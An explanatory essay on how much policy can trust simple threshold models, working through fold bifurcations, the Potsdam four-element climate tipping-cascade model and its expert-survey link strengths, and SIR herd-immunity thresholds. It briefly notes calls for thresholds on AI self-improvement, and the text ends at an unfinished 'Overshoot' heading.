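# How much should policy trust toy dynamical models of cascading risk?

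## What a threshold model is and what policy asks of it

A threshold model is a set of equations whose behaviour changes in kind when one input passes a particular value. Ecologists use such models to study lakes that turn from clear to murky, climate scientists to study ice sheets and ocean currents, and epidemiologists to work out whether a disease will spread or die out. Many are toy models, which are deliberately simple and include only a few mechanisms. Governments are interested in threshold models because they seem to show where to set a limit.

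*Tipping elements can destabilize each other, leading to climate domino effects*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reports its scientists' argument that the world must cut emissions rapidly because the collapse of one part of the climate system could bring down others. In April 2020 Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, warned that hospitals would reach their limit in October if each infected person infected 1.1 others, in July at 1.2 and in June at 1.3, according to the news agency AFP in *Each virus-hit person infecting fewer than one other in Germany* (2020). In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research, because AI progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it.

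All of these arguments have the form "past this point, things run away", which affects what a government should do. If damage grows in step with its cause, a government can accept a little more of both, watch what happens and correct its course. At a threshold, the last small increase in the cause may do more damage than all the earlier ones together, and reversing it may not undo the damage. The case for a hard limit is then much stronger, provided that the threshold exists and that someone knows roughly where it lies. A good part of that case often rests on a few lines of mathematics, so it matters how much they can support.

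### One equation with a threshold

A single equation is enough to show the behaviour:

dx/dt = −x³ + x + c

Here x is the state of the system, written as one number, such as the density of algae in a lake or how far an ice sheet has melted. The parameter c is the outside pressure, such as the nutrients that run into the lake or the warming of the air. The left-hand side, dx/dt, is how fast the state changes. *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (Klose, Karle and colleagues, 2019) uses this equation for each part of a larger system. Each part is a tipping element, which in climate science means a large part of the climate system that researchers think has a threshold of this kind.

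The terms x and −x³ are feedbacks, meaning that the state affects its own rate of change. The term x pushes the state away from zero, and −x³ pushes it back, weakly near zero and strongly far from it. When c is 0, the two terms cancel at −1, 0 and 1. If a small push moves the system from −1 to −0.9, x changes at a rate of −0.171 and falls back toward −1. If the push moves it to −1.1, the rate is +0.231 and x rises back. This makes −1 a stable state, meaning that the system returns to it after a small push, and 1 is another. Zero is also a resting point, but any push sends the system away from it, so it is the boundary between values of x that lead to the lower state and values that lead to the upper one.

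If the system starts in the lower state and c rises slowly from 0, the lower state and the watershed move toward each other. They are at −0.88 and −0.21 when c = 0.2, at −0.79 and −0.34 when c = 0.3, and at −0.63 and −0.52 when c = 0.38. Just below c = 0.385 they meet at −0.58 and disappear. At c = 0.4 the only resting point left is the upper state, now at 1.16, so the system moves there. Raising c from 0 to 0.38 moves the state by 0.37, while raising it another 0.02 moves it by 1.79.

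The figure 0.385 is the height of the peak in the curve x³ − x. The system rests wherever this curve equals c. The curve rises to its peak of √(4/27), or about 0.385, at x = −1/√3, falls to a trough at x = 1/√3, and then rises again. A horizontal line at height c crosses the curve three times when c is between the trough and the peak, but only once when c is above the peak. The loss of a stable state as c rises past the peak is called a fold bifurcation.

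Lowering c a little does not return the system to the lower state. If c falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the lower state exists again, at −0.79, but the system is at 1.13, on the far side of the watershed, and stays in the upper state. It remains there even at c = 0. The upper state disappears only when c drops below −0.385, and the system then falls back to the lower one. This dependence on the path of c is called hysteresis.

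The change can still be reversed for a time, though, because the system moves very slowly just past the threshold. At c = 0.4, x passes −0.58 at a speed of 0.015, compared with 0.4 when it reaches zero. If c returns to 0.3 while x is still below −0.34, x falls back to −0.79. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, make the same point about coral reefs, where quick action can sometimes rescue a system already moving to another state.

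The equation cannot tell us where a real ice sheet's threshold lies, because the modeller puts the threshold in. Klose and colleagues write the equation in a more general form, ax − bx³ + c, with a threshold at 2√((a/3)³/b), and they choose a and b so that two stable states exist for some range of c. The software package PyCascades, introduced in *Modelling nonlinear dynamics of interacting tipping elements on complex networks* (2020), multiplies the cubic term by 4, which gives a threshold of about 0.19. In *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020), c is global warming, rescaled so that it equals the square root of 4/27 when warming reaches a critical temperature that the modellers supply for each tipping element. Studies of the real system have to provide that temperature, and the equation can then be used to work out what follows from it.

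Klose and colleagues give a good defence of using a simple equation to represent a complicated system. Near a fold, more complicated systems of the same class behave in qualitatively the same way, so the simplest one can stand for the rest. This argument holds only for systems that have a fold, so modellers need evidence that their system has one. Catastrophe theory, an earlier and popular use of equations from this family, lost most of its influence because its loose applications drew so much criticism.

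Not every runaway process is a fold, either. An epidemic grows when each case infects more than one other person on average, and cases fall again, without hysteresis, once a country pushes that number back below one. Merkel linked a reproduction number below one to the end of exponential growth in *Meeting of the corona cabinet*, a statement on the German government's site. The AI argument concerns growth that feeds on itself, with no second resting state in view. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Reversibility therefore has to be argued separately for each field.

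### Lines in equations and lines in rules

A model threshold is the value of an input at which the model's behaviour changes qualitatively. A policy threshold is a number in a law, target or plan that triggers a duty or an action. The two are easily confused, and Germany in 2020 shows why they should be kept separate. The model threshold was a reproduction number of one. The policy threshold, which Merkel announced in May (Bundesregierung, *Further opening*), was 50 new cases per 100,000 inhabitants in seven days, above which a district had to plan new restrictions. The virus does not spread differently once a district passes 50 cases. Infections are growing in a district at 40 with a reproduction number of 1.3, and shrinking in a district at 60 with a reproduction number of 0.8.

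The best-known climate limit, 1.5 °C of warming, is also a policy threshold. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research on which warming beyond 1.5 °C could trigger several tipping points, and notes that some of the critical temperatures may be lower. No single fold lies at 1.5 °C. This matters in practice because the United Nations now calls a breach unavoidable and wants to focus on limiting the overshoot, according to The Irish Times' *Battle lost to limit global heating to 1.5 degrees* (2026). The length of the overshoot might matter little if 1.5 °C were itself a fold and the system had already tipped, but it could matter a great deal if the relevant parts of the climate respond slowly, as x does just past 0.385.

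In AI, politicians have asked for the policy threshold first. Leaders including those of Germany, Canada and Kenya signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published in September. They want UN member states to explore creating an institution that could convene governments when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Three days later, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to agree on a common threshold for recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself), but neither text gives a number.

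A model threshold can be wrong because modelers don't know the right numbers to put into the equations (parameter uncertainty) or because the equations themselves are wrong for the system (structural error).

Modellers usually handle parameter uncertainty with a Monte Carlo ensemble, in which they run one model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges. If the equations and the ranges are right, the share of runs that end in some outcome estimates its probability.

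The fold equation shows how much the estimated risk depends on the ranges chosen for the parameters. If b is fixed at 1 and a is equally likely to take any value between 0.8 and 1.2, the threshold lies between 0.275 and 0.506 instead of at exactly 0.385. The share of runs that tip then rises gradually with c, reaching about 12 per cent at c = 0.3 and half at c = 0.385. Widening the range for a to between 0.7 and 1.3 doubles the share that tips at c = 0.3 to 24 per cent, without any new information about the system.

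An ensemble of this sort cannot reveal errors in the model's structure. Every run above contains a fold, because positive values of a and b guarantee one. If the real system had no second stable state, the ensemble would still produce a threshold with plausible-looking error bars.

Random fluctuations can also carry a real system over the watershed before it reaches a fold. A sudden push of 0.45 is enough at c = 0.3, and a push of 0.11 is enough at c = 0.38. A system can also tip because conditions change too quickly. Hastings and colleagues point out that the fold picture assumes outside conditions change infinitely slowly, while the climate is probably changing fast compared with the time ecosystems need to recover. Fang and colleagues use a one-equation model of the planet's temperature in which the parameters move between the same start and end at different rates. The critical rate is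 about 0.175, so the temperature keeps up with the change at 0.16 but tips at 0.18. Both runs would be allowed under a policy that limited only how far the parameters moved. For systems that never settle but keep cycling or fluctuating chaotically, Hastings and colleagues would replace the single critical value with a distribution of tipping probabilities.

### Four uses and the evidence for each

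Whether a toy model is useful for policy depends on what it is used for. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify a simulation model, and that agreement with observations gives it only partial support. The philosopher Wendy Parker, who discusses their paper in *Model Evaluation* (2020), goes further. Scientists usually know from the outset that a model is false, because they simplified it on purpose, so it makes little sense to ask whether observations confirm it. An evaluator can instead ask whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

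Parker calls a model adequate in one instance if using it there achieves the purpose, and adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way, in those circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose. Adequacy therefore depends on the user and the method as much as on how well the model matches the world. A model with highly accurate equations can fail as an explanation because its user cannot see which part matters, and this is the best general argument for toy models.

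Toy models have four uses in policy arguments. The least demanding is to show that something is possible. Klose and colleagues found that a coupled element can tip before it reaches its own threshold, and they applied the result to Greenland's ice and the Atlantic circulation in what they call a narrative way. This use requires correct mathematics and assumptions consistent with what scientists know, but not precise values of a and b. Much of the AI employees' statement is also about what is possible. Its signatories claim that the risk is real, while granting that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict.

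Explaining a mechanism takes more evidence. The fold equation offers a reason why a lake might stay murky after farmers cut their fertiliser use, but other processes could have the same effect, and only evidence from the lake can show that this feedback is at work there. Whether a model suits a purpose also depends on how the modellers built it. Parker's example is a climate model with a slab ocean, which has no internal currents. It may serve other purposes well, but it can't show how ocean currents will change.

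A model used to compare options can get the size of each outcome wrong and still rank the options correctly, so the evidence that matters is whether its known errors would change the ranking. Parker's example is a study by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who used a fast, coarse model to screen and rank water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. They checked whether, for past years, the model put the water in a set of lakes on the correct side of the level at which serious damage begins. They also checked whether stronger dikes in the model reduced flood damage by amounts that experts found plausible.

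Forecasting a number or a date is the hardest use. The best test is a record of similar forecasts, which exists for some models. Forecasters who predict storm surges 48 hours ahead, for example, find out two days later whether they were right. No such record can exist for the first collapse of an ice sheet. Indirect tests on other cases help, but less so the more those cases differ from the one in question. A fold also amplifies errors in a, so an error of 20 per cent in a moves the threshold by about 30 per cent.

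Climate scientists already work this way in part. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference abstract, describes how they gave some of the latest large climate models less or no weight when estimating future warming, but still used them for some other variables.

The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that the standard is too demanding to be useful. Evaluators may never be able to tell whether a model is adequate for long-range climate prediction, so he thinks they should ask only whether its results are real possibilities, meaning roughly that there is no good reason to rule them out. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to meet. The reply is philosophically sound but leaves a problem for policy, because a model judged adequate for that purpose in a journal can later be used in a ministry for a more demanding one. Wallis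 (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can also fail as a standard for data when the people who generate the data are separate from those who use them. The same could happen with models used in policy, since modellers and ministers are at least as far apart.

Merkel's warning of April 2020 contained two of these uses. Her claim that a reproduction number of 1.3 would fill the hospitals sooner than 1.1 is a comparison, and it holds even with large errors in the inputs. The months she gave, October, July and June, are forecasts, and they depend on the number of people already infected, the number of beds, and a whole population behaving the same way for months. The decision relied on the comparison. The Bundesregierung's *A fragile interim success* records that Merkel and the state premiers extended contact restrictions to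 3 May, let shops of up to 800 square metres open, and agreed to review the figures every two weeks.

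## How climate models produce tipping cascades

The warning that the collapse of one part of the climate could bring down others draws heavily on a model made of four coupled fold equations. Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021) built the model at the Potsdam institute and describe it in *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming*. It covers the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest, and the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. The team chose simple equations because an ice sheet takes thousands of years to melt, and detailed climate models are too slow to simulate that millions of times.

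### Four equations and seven links

In each equation, x is −1 when the element is in its original state and about 1 when it has tipped. As before, the pressure c rises in proportion to global warming and reaches 0.385, the fold, at the element's critical temperature. Nobody knows the four critical temperatures precisely, so the team took a range for each from earlier research. They also gave each element a typical time to tip.

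| Element | Critical temperature (°C above pre-industrial) | Time to tip at 4 °C of warming (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8–3.2 | 4,900 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 0.8–5.5 | 2,400 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 3.5–6.0 | 300 |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5–4.5 | 50 |

The evidence that the real elements have folds is uneven. For the overturning circulation, it dates to 1961, when the oceanographer Henry Stommel studied a model with a few connected boxes of water. The current carries salty water north, the salt makes the water dense enough to sink, and the sinking keeps the current going, so a weakened current can go on weakening. Several more detailed models show the same hysteresis. Greenland's surface sinks into warmer air as it melts, which speeds up the melting. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level that slopes down inland, so a retreat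 can sustain itself. The case for the Amazon is weaker. Wunderling and colleagues call it an open question whether the forest has one system-wide tipping point, yet their model includes one, with the narrowest range of threshold temperatures of the four elements.

The elements act on each other through an extra term on the right-hand side of each equation:

d × (s/10) × (x_j + 1)

Here x_j is the state of the neighbour, and x_j + 1 is zero while the neighbour is in its original state and about 2 once it has tipped. The number s is the strength of one link, and d is the interaction strength, a single setting for the whole network that the team varied from 0 to 1.

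There are seven links, and the three strongest can reach a magnitude of 10. Meltwater from Greenland weakens the overturning (up to +10), a weaker overturning cools Greenland and protects its ice (down to −10), and sea level rise from Greenland's melting destabilizes the West Antarctic ice sheet (up to +10). West Antarctica's melting has the same effect on Greenland, but more weakly (up to +2), and a collapsed overturning warms the south, which destabilizes West Antarctica (up to +1.5). The sign of the last two links is unknown. Meltwater from West Antarctica could strengthen or weaken the overturning, and a collapsed overturning would bring more rain to some parts of the Amazon and less to others.

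A small interaction strength can move a threshold a long way. This calculation uses the model's equation but does not come from the paper. Suppose d is 0.1, the link from Greenland to the overturning is 10, and the overturning would tip on its own at 4 °C. Once Greenland has tipped, it adds 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 to the pressure on the overturning. The overturning tips when the pressure reaches 0.385, so warming has to supply only the other 0.185, which happens at 4 × 0.185/0.385, or about 1.9 °C. The exact figure is slightly lower, because a tipped element settles a little above 1. If the link is 5.5, the middle of its range, the overturning tips at 2.9 °C, and if the link is 1, it tips at 3.8 °C.

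When d passes 0.19, a link of strength 10 supplies the whole 0.385 without any warming, so a tipped Greenland tips the overturning at any temperature. About four-fifths of the range that the team tried for d lies above 0.19. This probably explains why the average critical temperatures of West Antarctica and the overturning fall steeply as d rises to 0.2 and hardly change after that. At d = 1, the average is lower than without links by 2.75 °C for the overturning, 1.2 °C for West Antarctica and 0.5 °C for the Amazon. Greenland's average critical temperature tends to rise instead, because a collapsed overturning cools it.

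### Where the link strengths come from

The link strengths come from a survey. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler, Hall and colleagues questioned 52 scientists between October 2005 and April 2006 about five possible collapses. Forty-three gave probabilities, with 10 to 16 answering for each element. The team asked each scientist by what factor, if any, they would change their estimate for one element on learning that another had tipped. For the effect of Greenland on the overturning, the answers ranged from 1 (no effect) to 10 (a collapse of the overturning becomes ten times as probable).

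Wunderling and colleagues use these factors to set the link strength s. For a factor between 1 and 10, they draw s at random from that range. A tenfold reduction becomes an s of −10, and a factor between 0.3 and 3 becomes an s between −3 and 3.

The model converts the experts' ratios of probabilities into forces in an equation, which changes what the experts said. At 2 °C of warming, the overturning cannot tip by itself in this model, since its range starts at 3.5 °C, so multiplying its probability by ten should still give zero. Yet with d = 0.1 and a link of 10, a tipped Greenland gives the overturning a chance of about 27 per cent of tipping at 2 °C, and with d = 0.2 the collapse is certain. A factor of ten also makes no sense for an event that already has a probability of one half, because the result would exceed one. Kriegler and colleagues knew that the factor depends on the starting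 probability, but asked for a single range to keep the questionnaire simple.

The bottom of the range causes a smaller problem. An expert who answered 1 thought there was no effect, but a link of 1 still has an effect in the model. At d = 1 it adds 0.2, more than half of what an element needs to tip.

The translation therefore preserves the direction of the links and their rough order, but not their absolute size, which depends on d. Nobody has measured d. Wunderling and colleagues explain that there are too few data on past tipping events to estimate it, so they tried the whole range from 0 to 1.

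The survey also had limits. Participation was voluntary, which may have attracted scientists who were already worried. A third of the probability ranges covered at least half the span from 0 to 1. Only one or two experts could describe how a collapse of the overturning would affect the Amazon, and Kriegler and colleagues call that link particularly speculative. When they pooled the answers with equal weights, the probability of triggering at least one of the five collapses was between 10 and 86 per cent for warming of less than 2 °C above the 2000 level. That range reflects what the experts knew, and results from a later model that reuses their answers can't be more certain than the answers themselves.

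The philosophers Lam and Majszak (2022), in *Climate tipping points and expert judgment*, point out that the choice of the fold equation also rests on expert judgment, though one informed by theory, other models and evidence from past climates. They describe a loop in which models shape what experts believe and experts decide how to build models, and they discuss the concern that this loop causes overconfidence. Any agreement between the network model and expert opinion is therefore weak evidence for either, since the model already contains expert opinion.

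### Where the 61 per cent comes from

The team ran the model at 81 levels of warming, from 0 to 8 °C, and 51 values of d. For each combination they made 100 random draws of the four critical temperatures and seven link strengths. They repeated the draws for nine versions of the network to cover the two links with unknown signs, for a total of about 3.7 million runs. At least one element tipped in 61 per cent of the runs with up to 2 °C of warming. One element tipped in 22 per cent of these runs, two in 21 per cent, three in 15 per cent and all four in 3 per cent.

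Another calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that the 61 per cent follows almost entirely from two rows of the table of critical temperatures. Greenland's critical temperature is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 3.2 °C, so it is above 2 °C in half of the draws. West Antarctica's is above 2 °C in 74.5 per cent of them. The other two elements cannot tip on their own below 3.5 °C. The chance that nothing tips by 2 °C is therefore 0.5 × 0.745, or 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one tipping event. This calculation uses no differential equations, links or cascades. The two-point difference from 61 per cent is small enough to come from sampling.

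Wunderling and colleagues' own results point the same way. They recalculated the shares after capping the interaction strength at lower values:

| Highest interaction strength allowed | Any tipping (%) | One element (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) | Four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 61 | 22 | 21 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 61 | 26 | 18 | 14 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 61 | 31 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 61 | 42 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
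| 0.10 | 61 | 56 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The second column does not change, because the first element to tip has no tipped neighbour to push it. The links only matter after that. Cascades of two or more elements occur in 39 per cent of runs when d can go up to 1, but in only 5 per cent when d is capped at 0.1. Fang and colleagues write that interacting elements carry a substantially greater total risk than elements studied one by one. In this model, interactions increase the number of elements that tip but hardly change the chance that any element tips at all.

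A reader who takes 39 per cent as the probability of a cascade is therefore assuming that every interaction strength d between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The team made that assumption because they did not know d. It is a reasonable way to explore a model, but it provides no evidence about how likely cascades are.

The inputs also largely determine which element starts a cascade. Greenland starts up to 65 per cent of cascades, West Antarctica 23 per cent and the overturning 13 per cent. Wunderling and colleagues attribute this to the ice sheets' lower critical temperatures, and say the overturning passes cascades on because it has the most links. The Amazon never starts a cascade because no links lead out of it in the model.

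### What counts as a cascade

The team counted cascades by comparing runs that differ only by 0.1 °C of warming. For example, if two elements are in their original states at 1.5 °C and both have tipped at 1.6 °C, the team counts a cascade of two. The initiator is the element whose own critical temperature is closest to that level of warming.

The rule does not test whether one element caused the other to tip. Two elements could have nearly equal thresholds by chance, but that is rare. Below 2 °C, the critical temperatures of the two ice sheets fall into the same 0.1 °C step in only about 1 per cent of draws. The rule is more likely to miss real influence than to count a coincidence. If Greenland tips at 1.2 °C and lowers the overturning's threshold from 4 °C to about 1.8 °C, the rule counts them as two separate events.

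Researchers disagree about what counts as a tipping cascade. Klose, Wunderling and colleagues (2021) found in *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?* that some use the term only when one collapse causes another, while others use it for any sequence of collapses. They then showed that two elements modelled by linked fold equations can tip in different ways, depending on how close the second already is to its own fold.

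Suppose that the first element adds 0.2 to the pressure on the second when it tips. If the second is already under a pressure of 0.1, the total is 0.3, which is below its fold at 0.385, so it settles into a new resting state without tipping. It tips only if the pressure keeps rising, which Klose and colleagues call a two-phase cascade. If the second element is at 0.25, the total is 0.45, and it tips with no further increase in pressure, which is a domino cascade. When the second element is very close to its fold, the two tip together and nobody can tell which went first, which they call a joint cascade.

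The difference between two-phase and domino cascades matters greatly for policy. A government that sees Greenland's ice pass its threshold can still prevent the second step of a two-phase cascade by stopping further warming. In a domino cascade, the second collapse is already on its way, and the usual statistical warning signs, such as slower recovery from small disturbances, do not appear clearly beforehand. The start of Antarctic glaciation about 34 million years ago may have been a two-phase cascade. Ocean sediments from that time record a two-step change, which may reflect a shift in ocean overturning followed by the growth of the ice sheet as carbon dioxide slowly fell.

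Each run also holds warming constant for about 100,000 years, at least 20 times the longest tipping time. "Tipping at 2 °C" therefore means that the element would eventually tip if the world stayed at 2 °C for that long. Wunderling and colleagues describe the results as long-term commitments and warn against reading them as short-term projections. A follow-up, *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, simulates the same four elements along the temperature paths of particular emission scenarios, with 11,000 combinations of parameters for each path. That design is much closer to the question a government faces, because it lets the temperature fall again before a slow element has finished tipping.

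### Changing the model

Wunderling and colleagues say their approach generates hypotheses for more detailed models to examine, and they do not claim to make predictions. They also say that some of their assumptions are wrong in known ways. For instance, they drew every parameter independently, although the overturning's effects on Greenland and on West Antarctica are probably correlated, and they left out several links that would make the network less stable.

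They did make one check on the network's structure, by adding El Niño as a fifth element and running 11 million more simulations. El Niño is a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world, and some scientists think it could become more persistent in a warmer climate. The ice sheets still started most of the cascades (40 per cent for Greenland and 28 per cent for West Antarctica), and the size and frequency of cascades stayed about the same.

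The check shows that the results do not depend on having exactly four elements. It is a weak test of the equations, because the team gave El Niño the same fold as the others while acknowledging that this is not entirely appropriate. El Niño is an oscillation and would more plausibly change through a Hopf bifurcation, where a system switches between a steady state and regular cycles. The team also set its critical temperature between 3.5 and 7 °C, so it could hardly affect the results below 2 °C.

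In the 2021 model, warming causes tipping, but tipping does not affect the temperature. Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk (2025), in *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model*, let each tipped element raise or lower the global temperature. For example, the loss of the Amazon rainforest adds 0.2 °C, and a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation subtracts 0.5 °C. They also added two elements, the parts of East Antarctica where the ice rests below sea level and the sinking of surface water in the Labrador and Irminger seas near Greenland. They acknowledge choosing one of the new link strengths somewhat arbitrarily because they lacked data.

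The temperature feedback did not change the share of runs in which any element tipped, since an element has to tip before it can change the temperature, but it made large cascades rarer. Five elements tipped together in 6 per cent of runs with the feedback and 9 per cent without it, because the cooling from a collapsed ocean current protects the other elements. With the feedback, the Amazon could start a cascade by warming the planet, and it did so in 5 per cent of cases.

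The bigger change came from the inputs. Bdolach and colleagues used more recent estimates of the critical temperatures, which narrow West Antarctica's range from 0.8–5.5 °C to 1.0–3.0 °C and widen the overturning's from 3.5–6.0 °C to 1.4–8.0 °C. At least one element now tips by 2 °C of warming in 95 per cent of runs, up from 61 per cent. Most of that increase follows from the new ranges and the added elements, by the same arithmetic as before. With the new ranges and the original four elements, the chance of at least one tipping is about 79 per cent. Adding the convection near Greenland raises it to 86 per cent, close to the 85 per cent that Bdolach and colleagues found when they capped the interaction strength at 0.1.

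The remaining ten points or so come from the links, so in this larger network the coupling does affect whether anything tips. Judging from the equation, this is probably because an element that has warmed without tipping has a state somewhat above −1, so it already pushes slightly on its neighbours, and the six-element network has many more destabilising links.

Neither study changed the form of the coupling term, which assumes that the push on a neighbour grows in proportion to how far an element has tipped. This is sensible for sea level, because the water stays in the ocean after the ice has gone. It is doubtful for Greenland's effect on the overturning, because fresh water weakens the current as it flows into the North Atlantic, and most of it flows while the ice is melting. In the 2021 model, however, the push is strongest once the ice has gone and lasts forever, and its final size is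 the same whether the melting takes one thousand years or ten thousand.

Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2026), in *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements*, show how much the choice of coupling can matter. They study two fold equations in which an upstream element pushes on a downstream one, but not the reverse. They compare the usual linear coupling with a localised one, in which the push is strong only while the upstream element is passing between its two states. With linear coupling the push is permanent, and if it exceeds the downstream threshold, the downstream element tips however slowly it responds. With localised coupling the push rises above the threshold and then falls back below it, so a fast downstream element tips but a slow one may not move far enough in time.

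The maximum height of an overshoot that a system can undergo without tipping is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the overshoot's duration, so one that lasts twice as long can be only about a quarter as high. Ritchie and colleagues call a cascade accelerating when the downstream element is much faster than the upstream one, and decelerating when it is much slower.

By the tipping times in the 2021 model, the step from Greenland to the overturning is accelerating, since the overturning responds about 16 times as fast as the ice. The overturning would have time to collapse while the ice melts if the meltwater pushed it past its threshold. Whether that happens depends on the rate of melting, which the linear term leaves out. Greenland could therefore still tip the overturning under the more realistic coupling, but the model cannot predict at what temperature.

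Ritchie and colleagues also list seven possible sequences for a pair of elements. In one, only the upstream element tips. In others, the downstream element tips first because it was already near its threshold, or starts and finishes its collapse while the upstream element is still changing. This last sequence can happen only in an accelerating cascade, and earlier work by some of the same researchers found it hard to give useful warning of it.

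After all these changes, a tipped element in the models can still lower the temperature at which another one tips, and the ice sheets still start most cascades (68 per cent with El Niño included and 78 per cent in the adaptive model). The second result depends on the temperature ranges, which put the ice sheets among the first elements to tip. The percentages themselves are unreliable, because the share of runs that tip by 2 °C rose from 61 to 95 per cent within four years, and the frequency of cascades still depends on an interaction strength that nobody has measured.

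### Hothouse Earth and more detailed models

The most alarming version of the cascade argument is the "hothouse Earth" hypothesis, which Will Steffen and colleagues put forward in 2018. It holds that a global cascade could cause enough additional warming to push the planet into a much hotter state, from which it would not return on its own. Wunderling and colleagues cite the hypothesis as one motivation for their work, but their model cannot test it because it takes temperature as an input.

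The adaptive model can test a small part of the hypothesis. If all six elements tipped, the feedbacks that Bdolach and colleagues use would add up to about 0.6 °C of cooling, because the two ocean currents together lower the temperature by 1 °C and the other four elements raise it by only 0.43 °C. Such a cascade would be disastrous for other reasons, such as sea level rise, but it would not sustain itself through warming. The hypothesis remains open because the six elements do not include thawing permafrost or other sources of carbon.

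*A stable hothouse triggered by a tipping mechanism* (2026) uses a different kind of simple model, based on the whole planet's energy balance, and does find a hothouse: a second, much warmer stable state. The paper says the model's simplicity should temper confidence in the result. Averaging over the whole planet also hides cases where one region crosses a local threshold but the average does not. The model is good evidence that a hothouse state is mathematically possible, but poor evidence about how much carbon dioxide would take the real planet there.

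Detailed Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice on a grid and can have around a billion variables, have given mixed results so far. None of the models in CMIP6, the international comparison that informed the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), produces an abrupt collapse of the overturning this century. Yet the IPCC, which had previously called a collapse very unlikely, expressed only medium confidence that there will be none before 2100. Lam and Majszak attribute the change to a study in which the overturning collapsed in a global ocean model because fresh water arrived too quickly, even though the amount had not passed the usual threshold.

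*State transitions in land-vegetation systems emerge at Paris Agreement warming levels* (2026) reports abrupt shifts on land in CMIP6 models at warming levels that governments have agreed to try not to exceed.

The lack of a collapse in most detailed models is weaker evidence than it seems. Lam and Majszak list several reasons. The models may lack the feedbacks that matter, and modellers adjust them to match observations from a period that may contain no tipping. Modellers also tend to discard runs that show abrupt changes or become unstable, so the surviving models may be too stable. And a run that ends in 2100 cannot show what happens after many thousands of years, which is what the 2021 study examined. Detailed and simple models can therefore give different results without either being wrong for the period it simulates.

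Researchers are now trying to connect the two kinds of model. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review, notes that the earlier network models often assumed linear interactions instead of representing the physical processes. Newer simple models include those processes, and some groups now study interactions directly in Earth system models and use the output to improve the simple ones. That output could eventually replace the expert survey as the source of the link strengths.

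The largest coordinated effort is TipMIP, a comparison project that runs several Earth system models through the same scenarios. According to *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), the project is creating runs in which emissions rise, stay level and then fall. The falling phase is especially useful because Wunderling and colleagues only raised the temperature in their runs, so they could not test whether cooling would rescue an element that had begun to tip. A government that expects to overshoot its temperature target needs that information more than the share of runs that tip at 2 °C.

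## How epidemic models produce a threshold

The climate models take their threshold as an input. Epidemic models have an advantage because they calculate theirs from a measurement of how easily the disease spreads. This is the herd immunity threshold, the immune share of a population above which cases fall without other measures. But in 2020, estimates of this share for COVID-19 ranged from 6 per cent to more than 60 per cent, mainly because scientists made different assumptions about how much people differ from each other.

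### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the founding paper of the field in 1927. The version that most people now use, the SIR model, divides a population into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R), each written as a share of the whole:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The parameter β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. It equals the number of contacts a person has per day multiplied by the chance that a contact passes on the virus (Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér, 2023, *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*). The recovery rate is γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The model assumes that people are all alike, meet at random, and become permanently immune when they recover.

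The average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible is R0, which equals β/γ. The second equation can then be written as

dI/dt = γI(R0 × S − 1)

Infections grow while R0 × S is above 1, where S is the susceptible share of the population, and shrink when it is below 1. The threshold is the share that has caught the disease or been immunised by a vaccine when S reaches 1/R0, which is 1 − 1/R0. Suppose R0 is 2.5 and an infection lasts four days. Infections at first grow at a rate of 37.5 per cent a day. The rate is about 6 per cent when half the population is still susceptible and zero at 40 per cent, so the threshold is 60 per cent. At 30 per cent susceptible, infections shrink by about 6 per cent a day. If R0 is 15, roughly the value for measles, S has to fall to 1/15 and the threshold is about 93 per cent.

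The threshold is much more sensitive to R0 when R0 is low. Raising R0 from 2 to 3 moves the threshold from 50 to 67 per cent, while raising R0 from 12 to 18 moves it only from 92 to 94 per cent.

Cases can fall before a population reaches the threshold, because restrictions also lower transmission. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* (Thompson, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2020) gives the current reproduction number as (1 − i)(1 − p)R0, where i is the immune share and p is the reduction in transmission from control measures. If R0 is 2.5 and measures cut transmission by 40 per cent, cases start to fall when a third of people are immune. If the government then lifts the measures, each case infects about 1.7 others and the epidemic resumes.

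### Overshoot

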